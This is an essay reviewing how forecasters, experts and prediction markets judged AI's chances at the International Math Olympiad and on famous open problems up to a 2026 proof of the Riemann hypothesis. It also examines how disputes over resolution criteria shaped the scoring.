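On 25 July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of the six problems from that year's Olympiad. They scored 28 points, one short of gold. According to Willison, people first translated the problems into formal mathematical language, and the systems then took up to three days on some of them, longer than contestants get. Bettors on Manifold put the chance of an AI gold medal at 69% that day.

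Reasoning models made traders even more confident. In the comments on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, one trader linked to OpenAI's announcement of o1 and wrote that a model might not need special mathematical training, only more time to think about hard problems. But the price fell as the 2025 contest approached. A commenter on *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025) put it at about 40% just before the announcement on 19 July, after which it jumped to 93%.

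The price was lower in July 2025 than a year earlier, even though the systems had clearly improved. One explanation at the time was that traders increasingly suspected nobody would make a serious attempt, because no company had reported scores near gold on similar contests. As with Go, the forecast depended on effort as well as ability. Traders who judged by released models had another reason for doubt. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved "no" because the public couldn't use the systems that won gold.

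### What people at OpenAI expected

Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's attempt, had been a student of Jacob Steinhardt, the professor behind the Hypermind contest. When Wei announced the result, he recalled that Steinhardt had asked him in 2021 to predict the best MATH score in July 2025. Wei had predicted 30%, well below even the Hypermind crowd's forecast, and had thought everyone else was too optimistic. He presumably told the story because his forecast contrasted so sharply with a gold medal, so it is weak evidence of what other researchers expected in 2021.

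Wei was doubtful about the Olympiad too. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, he recalls Noam Brown, a colleague, asking him during his first week at OpenAI when a model would win gold. Wei thought 2025 "really unlikely". About two months before the contest, Brown offered to bet another OpenAI researcher that the team would succeed. The researcher said there was "really no chance", but also that he would gladly take two-to-one odds against the model. Those are quite different forecasts, since the bet is worth taking at any probability of gold below one third, while "no chance" suggests a probability close to zero. They never made the bet because the researcher felt it would be bad form to bet against the team.

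Sheryl Hsu, the third member of the core team, told Scientific American that she changed her mind after an internal test in which the team let the model think for hours instead of minutes. When Wei graded the answers, gold began to look possible (*Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, 2025). On the day of the announcement, Brown wrote that the result had surprised even many researchers at OpenAI (reproduced in Willison, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, 2025).

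The people recalling this had a success to promote, and they may have overstated their surprise because it makes a better story. Still, their recollections suggest that private information hadn't made OpenAI's staff much more confident than outside traders were.

### Five problems out of six

OpenAI's model solved problems 1 to 5 and gave no answer to problem 6. It scored 35 points, the minimum for gold, and only 26 of the 630 students scored higher. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same score on the same five problems (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). Both companies used language models that wrote proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limits. The Olympiad's graders marked DeepMind's proofs, while OpenAI hired three former medallists to mark its model's proofs.

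Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the AI results at the Olympiad revealed little about progress because of the problems the organisers set. It relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, on a scale where 50 means "brutal".

| Problem | Subject | Chen's rating | Solved by both models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Yes |
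| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Yes |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Yes |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Yes |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Yes |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | No |

The 2025 Olympiad had five problems rated 25 or below, which was true of only one other contest since 2000. AI had already solved harder problems. AlphaProof solved one rated 40 in 2024, and in May 2025 Google reported that its Deep Think system had solved one rated 30 from the American national olympiad. The 2025 Olympiad had no problems rated between 25 and 50, so its results could not show whether the new models had improved in that range.

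Problem 3 shows what Epoch AI means by a problem that can be solved by doing the obvious thing. It concerns functions *f* on the positive integers for which *f*(*a*) divides *b*^*a* − *f*(*b*)^*f*(*a*) for all *a* and *b*. Contestants have to find how large *f*(*n*) can be relative to *n*. A natural first step is to set *a* and *b* both equal to *n*, which shows that *f*(*n*) divides *n*^*n* − *f*(*n*)^*f*(*n*). Since *f*(*n*) divides the second term, it must also divide *n*^*n*. Trying prime numbers next gives most of the rest of the solution. Problem 6 can't be solved this way. The task is to find the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 by 2025 grid while leaving one square bare in every row and column. The obvious answer, 4048, is far too high, and no language model found the right one.

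Epoch AI does credit the models with becoming more reliable, which may matter more for the forecasts than the title of its piece suggests. Gold required five correct proofs, with only one submission for each. If failures are independent, a model that solves each of the five problems 70% of the time gets all five only 17% of the time. At 95% per problem, that rises to 77%. A model can therefore go from unlikely to likely to win gold without being able to solve any new problems.

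Several kinds of systems were close to this level. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released before the contest. With many attempts at each problem, the model solved problem 3 and earned substantial partial credit on two others. A professor at the University of California, Los Angeles reported getting gold from the same model after the contest, using a system of repeated prompts and no further training. The company Harmonic also solved the same five problems with a program that, like AlphaProof, writes formal proofs. OpenAI's result depended on new training techniques and much longer thinking. But if the professor's result holds up, an existing model could have reached gold without the new training, so it is hard to call this a method-driven jump.

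### What an easy paper means for the forecasts

Epoch AI had made the point about luck before the contest, when it called medals "a fickle metric". Its own forecasts had mixed results. It gave a 60% chance that a language model would solve at least three problems, which happened comfortably. It gave a 5% chance that one would either solve problem 3 or 6 or find a creative solution, but both models solved problem 3, which Epoch AI had assumed would be hard, as it usually is. It also gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if Google released its results, but Google entered a different system.

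The market price is partly defensible because the 2025 paper was easy. A system that reliably solves easy and medium problems but no hard ones would solve four problems in an ordinary year, which was enough for gold in three of the past ten years. Traders who knew exactly how good the 2025 models were, but not which problems the organisers would set, might reasonably have put the chance of gold at about 30%, plus a little for the possibility of an unusually easy paper. A price of 40% therefore looks sensible. If the paper had included two hard problems of normal difficulty, the same models would probably have won silver, and the price would now look slightly too high.

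Luck can't also explain the errors in the forecasts of gold in 2039 and 2043. AI systems achieved perfect scores in 2026, so a harder exam would have delayed gold by only about a year.

It also doesn't fully excuse Christiano's 8%, because he had allowed for it. He raised his estimate from 4% partly because some papers are much easier for machines than others, and an AI would get four chances. His forecast for the hardest problem was meant to be less sensitive to this, and no AI met its terms. AlphaProof came close in 2024 by solving problem 6. But Christiano's rule counted problem 3 as the hardest if it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, as happened that year, and AlphaProof failed to solve problem 3.

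### How far the result should move anyone

Christiano confirmed that the gold medal counted, although people had argued over the bet's exact wording. Yudkowsky had given the event a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1. Someone who had trusted their views equally should now trust Yudkowsky's twice as much as Christiano's, moving from 50% to about 67%. Someone who had started at 25% for Yudkowsky's view should move to 40%. The stake was one bit because doubling the odds corresponds to one bit of information.

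If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92 to 84 in Christiano's favour, and the person who trusted them equally would have raised their trust in Christiano only from 50% to about 52%. In the original exchange, Christiano gave the example of eight such bets, with his probability at 4% and Yudkowsky's at 12%. If the bets were independent, Christiano would need to win all eight to double his credit, while Yudkowsky would come out ahead by a factor of about 1.6 if he won just one.

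Even giving Yudkowsky 2 to 1 credit over Christiano is probably too much. When a commenter objected that neither man had put much effort into the question, Christiano largely agreed and moved his rule for reweighting their views to a footnote. He had thought about his number for a few hours, while Yudkowsky had spent rather less time and doubled somebody else's figure. Yudkowsky also still thought AI was about five times more likely to miss gold than to win it. A commenter who said 30% in the same thread deserves nearly twice as much credit as Yudkowsky on this one question. *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a bet made at even odds in 2023, which implies a probability above half, but the bettor had another year of progress to go on.

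Christiano had also said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world on a very large scale) by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, again doubling the odds. He said he would raise it less if an AI won gold in only some of the four years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. He had probably made some of that change before the contest. In a note on Manifold written before the result, he placed the previous four years of public progress in mathematics near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

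## What did forecasters expect of AI on famous open problems in 2026?

Olympiad problems have known solutions, and graders can give partial credit for an incomplete proof. An open problem, which nobody has yet solved, is recorded only as solved or unsolved, so forecasters have no score to extrapolate and may see no sign of progress until someone announces a proof.

The rate at which mathematicians settled conjectures in the past is a rough substitute for a trend. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* took well-known conjectures from Wikipedia and found that about half were settled within 100 years, which implies a 0.7% chance per year for any one conjecture. Six of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000, were still open at the start of 2026. At the historical rate, the chance that at least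 one of six conjectures is settled in a given year is about 4%. AI Impacts warns that various biases probably distort its estimate. The estimate also comes from a period when people did the work.

### From unit distances to Riemann

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes it as the first somewhat famous problem solved by a language model. A mathematician commenting in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) would have recommended the proof to the Annals of Mathematics, a leading journal, "without any hesitation". The mathematician also bet that progress would not soon level off, and that AI would soon solve many problems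 that would be "hard to explain away as easier than expected".

Many lesser results followed over the summer. By August, papers that made substantial use of AI had named 717 open problems, of which only 103 remained fully open, according to *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026). The solved problems included a 1956 puzzle about the best route out of a forest for someone lost in it.

On 8 September OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium problems asks whether solutions to these equations always stay smooth. About ten thousand AI agents worked for 88 hours and proved that a smooth outside force can drive a solution to a singularity, where some quantity becomes infinite. This covers the versions of the problem with an outside force, but most people have in mind the versions without one (*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, 2026).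 *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on a rival proof with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, called the result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment".

On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. Williams reports 706, while Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, counts 722 manuscripts. One of them brought mathematicians closer to the Riemann hypothesis.

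Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Riemann thought all the zeros that matter lie on one line, the critical line. If they do, the standard estimate for the number of primes up to *n* is never wrong by much more than √*n*. Before October, mathematicians knew only that the zeros lie less than 1/2 away from the line, which doesn't limit the error to any fixed power of *n* below 1. OpenAI's proof reduced the distance to at most 3/8, which limits the error to roughly *n*^(7/8). Human experts then worked through the argument, and one said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that its implications were "staggering".

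On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. By the next day, independent mathematicians had confirmed it with several checking programs. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford revealed that Alessandro Masullo had been writing a proof of about 900 pages without AI. Masullo says it is far from ready.

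### What was new

Alpöge's letter, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes the argument as a descendant of one by Stepanov. Stepanov's argument counts points to prove a relative of the Riemann hypothesis that concerns curves instead of whole numbers. It uses a function that has a zero repeated many times at every point being counted. For example, a polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a zero repeated 50 times at each point, there can be at most 20 points.

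Repeated zeros are hard to imitate with whole numbers, because finding them involves differentiation, and whole numbers have no derivative in the ordinary sense. Alpöge and Claude used a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, with each lift playing the role of one repeat. Alpöge thought of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and guided the search to a similar situation in the real problem. Claude then worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge wrote that near the end "Claude far outpaced me".

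In July, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) observed that even the most impressive AI results in mathematics only applied known techniques. The Riemann proof seems to go further, though its ingredients are old. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao told Dwarkesh Patel that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alpöge's account fits the second.

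Outsiders know less about what had changed in the AI, because OpenAI used an internal model for Navier–Stokes and Alpöge used an unreleased Anthropic model. WebWire's *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future* describes companies setting thousands of agents to work on a single problem, which suggests that spending mattered a great deal.

A controlled test also points to the models. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested five models on 68 of Erdős's open problems, chosen in advance, with the same budget of $300 per problem. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none. More spending per problem can't explain that difference, but a larger model, better training or a new technique could. People outside the companies therefore can't apply the working test for a method-driven jump, because it requires knowing what the old method would have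 achieved at a larger size. AI still failed to solve 97% of these problems shortly before the October release, at least on a small budget.

### The expert panel of 2025

Some early forecasts about AI and the Millennium Prize Problems were too high. In late 2024, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models would solve one of the problems in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* scores as false. The Metaculus crowd was right to be more cautious. In November 2024, it gave a 1% chance that an AI would solve one before July 2025, on the question *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, by clearthis and Caracoa.

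The best record of expert opinion comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, the panel estimated the probability that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem. The median estimate from 277 experts was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). The superforecasters' median for 2030 was 20.5%.

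This is much better evidence than the remarks people remembered about Go, because the institute chose the question a year before anything happened and recorded the answers of a whole panel. The Riemann hypothesis was also an obvious example well in advance. Nick Bostrom used it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he also estimated that world-champion Go was about a decade away.

The 20% figure was surprisingly low, because it suggests the panel expected AI to do about as much in five years as mathematicians would normally have done without it. At the historical rate from AI Impacts, the chance of solving at least one of six problems in that time is about 19%. The Millennium problems may be harder than the average famous conjecture, however, so their chance may be lower.

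If the experts thought the chance was about the same each year, a 20% chance by the end of 2030 implies about a 4% chance by the Navier–Stokes announcement and 5% by the Riemann proof. On that assumption, the outcome fell near the 5th percentile of a typical expert's distribution. It was probably a little less surprising, because some forecasters had lowered their numbers to allow for the Clay Institute's two-year wait before recognising a solution.

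Individual experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving at least a 50% chance by 2030 and another quarter giving 10% or less. Those with high forecasts often cited DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were within "a year or year and a half" of solving one of the problems. Reports later identified it as Navier–Stokes. OpenAI solved it first, announcing its solution 20 months after Hassabis spoke, two months later than his longest estimate.

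Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, gave 40% by 2030, twice the median. He told Reynolds, in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, that Hassabis's statement had influenced him most. He had considered whether Hassabis was exaggerating and decided the claim deserved some weight. He also thought he was more likely to be underestimating progress than overestimating it.

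Experts with low forecasts tended to ignore the statement or discount it as company publicity. One cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. Others thought an Olympiad medal was poor evidence, because contestants solve Olympiad problems in an afternoon with known techniques. They also thought language models couldn't produce the necessary conceptual breakthroughs. Several expected AI to need entirely new architectures. Their distinction between contest problems and research was reasonable in 2025, but they couldn't use it to judge how long AI would take to get from one to the other.

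### Forecasts for 2026 itself

In a January 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra listed five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. She scored these forecasts in August (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

| Area | Task given about 80% | By August | Task given about 20% | By August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
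| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player of Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a short film of festival quality | Not done |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make an excellent long text game | Not done |
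| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Arguably done |

Several systems got perfect scores of 42 in July, which settled the Olympiad forecast. The forecast about a journal paper is harder to judge. When Cotra first declared that AI had passed this mark, several people objected that it could find new proofs but couldn't explain them well enough to write the paper. Cotra called the result ambiguous, but "beaten in spirit", because the forecast had mainly been about the mathematics. The comment about the Annals supports Cotra's view, since it suggests that the mathematics had reached that standard by May.

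One success out of five is what to expect from events with a 20% chance, so the harder list looks well calibrated so far, though it had over four months left to run. Cotra was surprised that mathematics was "clearly well ahead" of the forecasts while logistics and video were roughly on schedule. Friends had warned that the 2026 forecasts as a whole were too bold. The year before, Cotra had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark but underestimated it on FrontierMath, where OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from about 2% to 24% a week after the forecast.

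Forecasters who expected little from AI in the spring were also right. Epoch AI had assembled a set of open problems, graded by mathematicians for importance, so that people could compare the number AI solved with the number it could have solved. In Metaculus' *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems*, 118 forecasters predicted how many AI would have solved by 1 May 2026. They gave about 63% to "1 or fewer", which was correct, 29% to two, and 8% to more than two.

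The slow progress soon ended. OpenAI announced the unit distance result 19 days after the deadline, and by autumn people and AI had solved ten of the set's 49 problems, five of them by AI alone, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). They had solved eight of the 40 problems in the two less important grades and two of the nine in the top two grades. These numbers are small, but they don't suggest that AI was solving only the least important problems.

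### The last weeks before the Riemann proof

As late as July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus put a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s. It had moved to 2035 a few days before Alpöge's announcement.

Old forecasts probably kept this date from moving earlier. People may not return to a long-running question for months or years after entering a forecast, but their forecasts still count. Suppose 30 of 50 forecasters last visited in spring and chose years after 2040, while the other 20 returned after OpenAI's October release and chose years before 2030. The median would still be after 2040. A site can reduce the problem by giving newer forecasts more weight, but it can't know what the absent forecasters now think. Mowshowitz makes the same point and suggests that people really expected a date somewhat earlier than 2035, but nowhere near 2026.

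Some of these crowds were also very small. In November 2025, the page for isinlor (2020), *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, showed a 38% chance. It also listed a median forecast, from 20 people, of June 2035 for when an AI working independently would solve a Millennium problem and have its solution published. By June 2026, the median on Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) had moved six months later, to December 2035, with only 17 forecasters. AI produced its first result worthy of the Annals between those two readings.

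Old entries can't explain the whole miss, because superforecasters who answered a new question weren't much more optimistic about Riemann. Williams reports that in LEAP's thirteenth round of questions, they gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. They presumably answered after the Navier–Stokes announcement, when less than four months of the year remained. A 10% chance over that period amounts to at least 28% a year, far above the roughly 4% a year implied by the panel's 2025 forecast. But five problems were still open. If the superforecasters thought them equally likely to be solved, their forecast implies about 7% a year for Riemann, close to the 8% or so implied by a median of 2035. The rate would be higher if they answered in late October or November, but their forecast would still imply that a proof in November was very unlikely.

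In February, a small Manifold market, *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, had been more optimistic. It gave a 25% chance of a proof, with 20 of those points on people and AI working together, but it had only 16 traders, so one person could have set that probability. In April, Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* stood at 3%, which was a reasonable forecast about OpenAI but little evidence about Anthropic's chances.

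Terence Tao's date of 2050 was the forecast people quoted most after the proof, though most of them got it second-hand. Häggström cites a post on X and dates the remark to about a month before the other forecasts. Williams links to a video and says Tao "speculated" that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Neither reports a probability, so 2050 could have been Tao's median or just an example of a distant date. If Häggström's timing is right, Tao made the remark after OpenAI's October release, when the 3/8 result was already public.

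Tao's remarks in the March interview, which Hvylya reports, help explain his date. He said that teams of people and AI would dominate mathematics "for a lot longer", because AI was very good at some things and terrible at others. The Riemann proof fits this view, since it came from a mathematician working with an AI, but his date was wrong because such a team needed far less time than he had thought.

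The computer scientist Scott Aaronson came closer to being right, because he declined to give a date. At a dinner on 19 November, someone asked him how long an AI would take to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and suggested several more years. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things anymore, as he recalled the next day in Aaronson (2026), *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. He pointed to the 3/8 result, which he thought already had most of the consequences for number theory that a full proof would have.

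Aaronson's reasoning was better than a guess. An open problem has no score, but the greatest possible distance of a zero from the critical line works something like a score. It had stood at 1/2 for as long as anyone had studied the problem, and OpenAI had just reduced it by a quarter. That didn't imply a full proof within six weeks, but it was a good reason to stop relying on the problem's long history of failed attempts. But Aaronson told the story only after the news broke, and his answer wouldn't have scored well as a forecast because it contained no number. A commenter on his blog had been more definite, and claimed to have won a one-penny bet that someone would settle the hypothesis by the end of 2027.

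Claude's forecast was worse than any of these. The forecaster Peter Wildeford posted an answer in which Claude gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Even the Metaculus median of 2035 implies a chance of about 0.9% over 40 days, roughly seventeen times as high. When Claude reviewed the forecast afterwards, it said its biggest mistake was not considering that someone might be asking because the proof had already appeared.

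## How do disputes over resolution criteria affect the record?

Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether a forecast question or bet came true. Models from two companies each solved five of the six Olympiad problems in July 2025, but markets on an AI gold medal did not all come out the same way. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad*, which required only that an AI "win Gold", resolved yes within days. Another Manifold market, limited to models the public could use before the contest, resolved no. On Polymarket's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, a real-money question with about a million dollars in trades, the last recorded trades priced "no" at 99.9 cents. Scoring forecasters on these results would reward optimists on the first market and pessimists on the other two, although all three concerned the same exam.

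### Three probabilities in one

A forecast on such a question combines three separate judgements:

P(yes) = P(capability exists) × P(it is tested and reported in time, given that) × P(every clause is met, given both)

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that some AI will be able to win gold by the deadline. If one can, they see an 80% chance that a company will test it and publish the result in time. If that happens too, they see a 50% chance that the system will meet every clause of the resolution criteria, including one that requires its developers to release the code. Their forecast is then 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 24%. A reader who takes the 24% as a forecast of AI's ability alone will underestimate the forecaster's optimism by more than half.

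A "no" is also weak evidence that the capability doesn't exist. In this example, the chance of a "no" is 76%, which includes a 36% chance of a "no" when the capability does exist. A forecaster who sees a "no" should still give a 47% chance (36/76) that the capability exists.

The formula leaves out the chance of a false "yes", where a question resolves "yes" without the capability. This can happen if a model trained on the answers, or if a company made many attempts and reported the best. Even a genuine "yes" may show little about progress, as Epoch AI argued about the 2025 medals.

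### Timing

Christiano's version of the Olympiad bet was about an AI "built before the IMO", while Yudkowsky had spoken of "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". Christiano's wording required a company to have a finished system before the students sat the exam, but Yudkowsky's arguably allowed it to try the problems as late as December.

Traders argued about this in early 2025, after OpenAI released its small reasoning model o3-mini. One of them, AdamK, thought that gold on the 2024 problems should count if OpenAI could confirm that the model had never seen them. Eric Neyman disagreed, replying that if o3 won gold on the 2024 problems but no model built before the 2025 contest won gold at that contest, the market should clearly resolve no. Christiano then said in the Manifold thread that he would judge only by the 2025 contest.

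Before the contest, Christiano also explained on Manifold what "built before" meant. The software and the computer cluster had to exist, with the settings for the attempt already chosen. The company could not adjust the system after seeing the problems, or make a hundred attempts and report whichever won gold. That last rule matters because a system with a 20% chance of gold on one attempt would win at least once in ten independent attempts 89% of the time. He would give a company the benefit of the doubt if it made its attempt within a week of the contest, and would be more suspicious of later attempts.

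By these rules the answer was yes. Both companies announced their results within a week of the exam. The answer is also yes under Yudkowsky's wording, since a capability that existed in July still existed in December. The main market had resolved yes by mid-November 2025, "with Paul confirming", according to a comment under Christiano's original post.

Some copies of the market's page are labeled "resolved Dec 9", but that label refers to a separate cash-prize version. Manifold closed that version in December 2024 with the result "N/A", seven months before any AI won gold. Anyone collecting outcomes from page headings could easily get both the date and the answer wrong.

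A looser reading of the resolution criteria makes Christiano's forecast look slightly better. He said he would have given 10% instead of 8% if companies had been allowed to attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year. Yudkowsky's 16% would then have given him a likelihood ratio of 1.6 to 1 instead of 2 to 1.

A different clause could have decided the bet in 2024, when DeepMind's systems scored one point below gold. An extra point for a partial solution would have given them a gold-medal score. The bet's literal terms would still not have been met, because the systems had taken up to three days on some problems and Christiano counted only complete solutions. Whether the result met the bet's intent would have been debatable, because the time limit was part of the challenge but more computers might have shortened the search.

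The market on publicly accessible models is harder to judge. Someone who appears to be its creator explained in another Manifold thread that the aim was to minimise the information that could pass from the contest to the model. The creator added that perhaps the question should have been whether the AI would produce its solutions on the days of the exam. Private models that met Christiano's conditions come close to satisfying that aim, but the creator had also meant to exclude internal systems like AlphaProof. The "no" was therefore correct under the market's wording and defensible given the creator's intent, but it isn't evidence of what the best AI could do.

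Traders on Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* disagreed about what counts as the model in the Los Angeles professor's paper, which reported gold from Gemini 2.5 Pro with a system of prompts. One trader, who admitted to having a stake in the outcome, objected that the prompts had not been public in time, that the paper's authors had given small hints on two problems, and that they didn't mention time limits. The market then stood at 5%.

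The rule's literal wording covered the model and didn't exclude later prompts, but the hints are a good reason to doubt that the test was fair. If the result counts, a public model was capable of gold by July 2025, and the traders who gave this a 5% chance look badly wrong.

### Form

Both bettors started from the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal to build a program that would win gold by writing formal proofs, which a computer can check. Its rules also required the developers to publish the program before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and made his forecast about the capability instead.

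Christiano accepted proofs in either formal or ordinary language. If people translated the problems for a formal system, the translation could not make them easier or supply an answer that contestants had to find for themselves. Google's and OpenAI's models both wrote proofs in ordinary language, so neither needed a translation. OpenAI had declined an invitation to a formal version of the contest, as one of its researchers says in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (Mowshowitz, 2025).

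Neither company met the terms of the Grand Challenge, which probably explains the price on Polymarket. The question there began with "any AI" getting a gold medal, but it relied on the Grand Challenge and the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize, a contest for openly shared models, to show a win. That made "no" the safe bet under the letter of the rules, even though the answer was yes by the evident intent of the title. Traders who bought "no" after July deserve credit for reading the rules carefully, but their success is not evidence that AI progress was slower than people thought.

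The open-source condition also makes the Metaculus crowd's early forecasts look somewhat worse than they were, because the post that listed them compared dates for an *open-source* AI with OpenAI's private model. But the forecasts were more than a decade too late, so allowing for this doesn't make them accurate.

The Math Olympiad's president confirmed that DeepMind had earned "a gold medal score", which is very likely what forecasters meant by an AI winning a medal. On the most literal reading, though, no AI has won one. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* (2025) called the medals "unofficial" and noted that the companies had used a computerized approximation of the exam. A rule requiring official grading would have excluded OpenAI, which hired its own graders, but the answer would still have been yes because of DeepMind.

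### Resources

Manifold's *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set* covered the first ARC puzzles and limited the cost of a run to roughly $10,000. o3 passed 85% on 20 December 2024, but the run cost far more than that, so the option for 1 January 2025 resolved no. The cheaper o3 run reached 83% on the public puzzles. One trader regretted having traded "too fast before reading the fine print". The rules included a note that it was unclear how to apply the limit to a private model with no published price, such as o3, but the run exceeded the limit by so much that the market could be resolved without settling this.

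"No" was the right answer by both the wording and the intent of the question, because a cost limit is a sensible part of a question about ARC. Greenblatt had already shown that making thousands of attempts at each puzzle could raise the score. But the result is misleading when people quote it without the limit, because an AI did reach 85% twelve days before the deadline.

The delay was longer for the ARC Prize, with almost two years between o3's score and the first grand prize. The conditions in Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?* explain the delay, because a winner needed to score 85% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with a fully open-source system, using about $0.42 of computing power per puzzle. In spring 2026, one participant pointed out that the best commercial model had reached about 77% and the best eligible system only 24%.

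The ARC-AGI-3 grand prize is still unclaimed, although commercial models have scored close to 100%. Prize dates are a good record of when cheap, open systems could solve the puzzles, but using them to date when any AI could do so makes pessimistic forecasts look more accurate than they were.

### Tools

In August 2023, researchers reported that GPT-4 had scored 84.3% on MATH with Code Interpreter, which let it write and run programs. The record without such help was 69.6% at the end of June. One reader of Steinhardt's review of the forecasts saw nothing in the Metaculus question's text that excluded the new score. Someone who had helped collect the benchmark's human scores replied that a comment under a related question had ruled out calculators in early 2022, but conceded that the rule might be missing from the question itself.

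The person who argued for excluding calculators said that the human test-takers hadn't used them, and that they make some competition problems much easier. A program can try a thousand possible answers and check which one fits, so a high score might show only that the model can set up a simple search. The same person didn't object to calculators on MMLU, because many of the exams it draws on permit them.

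The question's wording favoured counting the score, but the intent behind the benchmark was a reason to exclude it. In July 2022, the median Metaculus forecast for June 2024 was 83%. If scores achieved with tools count, AI passed 83% ten months early and the forecasters were too cautious. Otherwise, the record in June 2023 was still 13 points below the forecast, with a year to go.

Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* reproduces the terms of a bet that explicitly included the no-calculator rule. Matthew and Tamay would win if no more than one of several listed events happened by the end of 2025. One of these events was a gold medal for the IMO Grand Challenge, provided it was clear that the model had not trained on the questions. Because the bet allowed only one exception, a dispute about whether "IMO Grand Challenge" includes the challenge's open-source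 rule could decide who wins.

### Recognition

LEAP's question about the Millennium problems depends on the Clay Mathematics Institute's rules. According to Mayland, the superforecaster whom Reynolds interviewed, the rules require that a solution appear in a qualifying outlet, that at least two years pass after publication, and that mathematicians generally accept the solution. For a "yes" by the end of 2027, someone would therefore have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025.

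Mayland therefore gave only 2% for 2027. He found the discovery "super satisfying" because it let him give an extreme probability that should improve his Brier score. The panel's median for 2027 was 10%, which suggests that many members either missed the rule or were answering a looser question.

AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, so the two readings now give opposite results for the 2027 forecast:

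| Forecast for 2027 | Brier score if Clay must recognise the solution | Brier score if a confirmed proof is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Mayland, 2% | 0.0004 | 0.96 |
| Panel median, 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Lower scores are better, so Mayland beats the panel on the first reading and loses to it on the second. The first is the fair way to score him because he answered the question as written. But citing his 2% as an example of doubt about AI would be a mistake, since he gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median.

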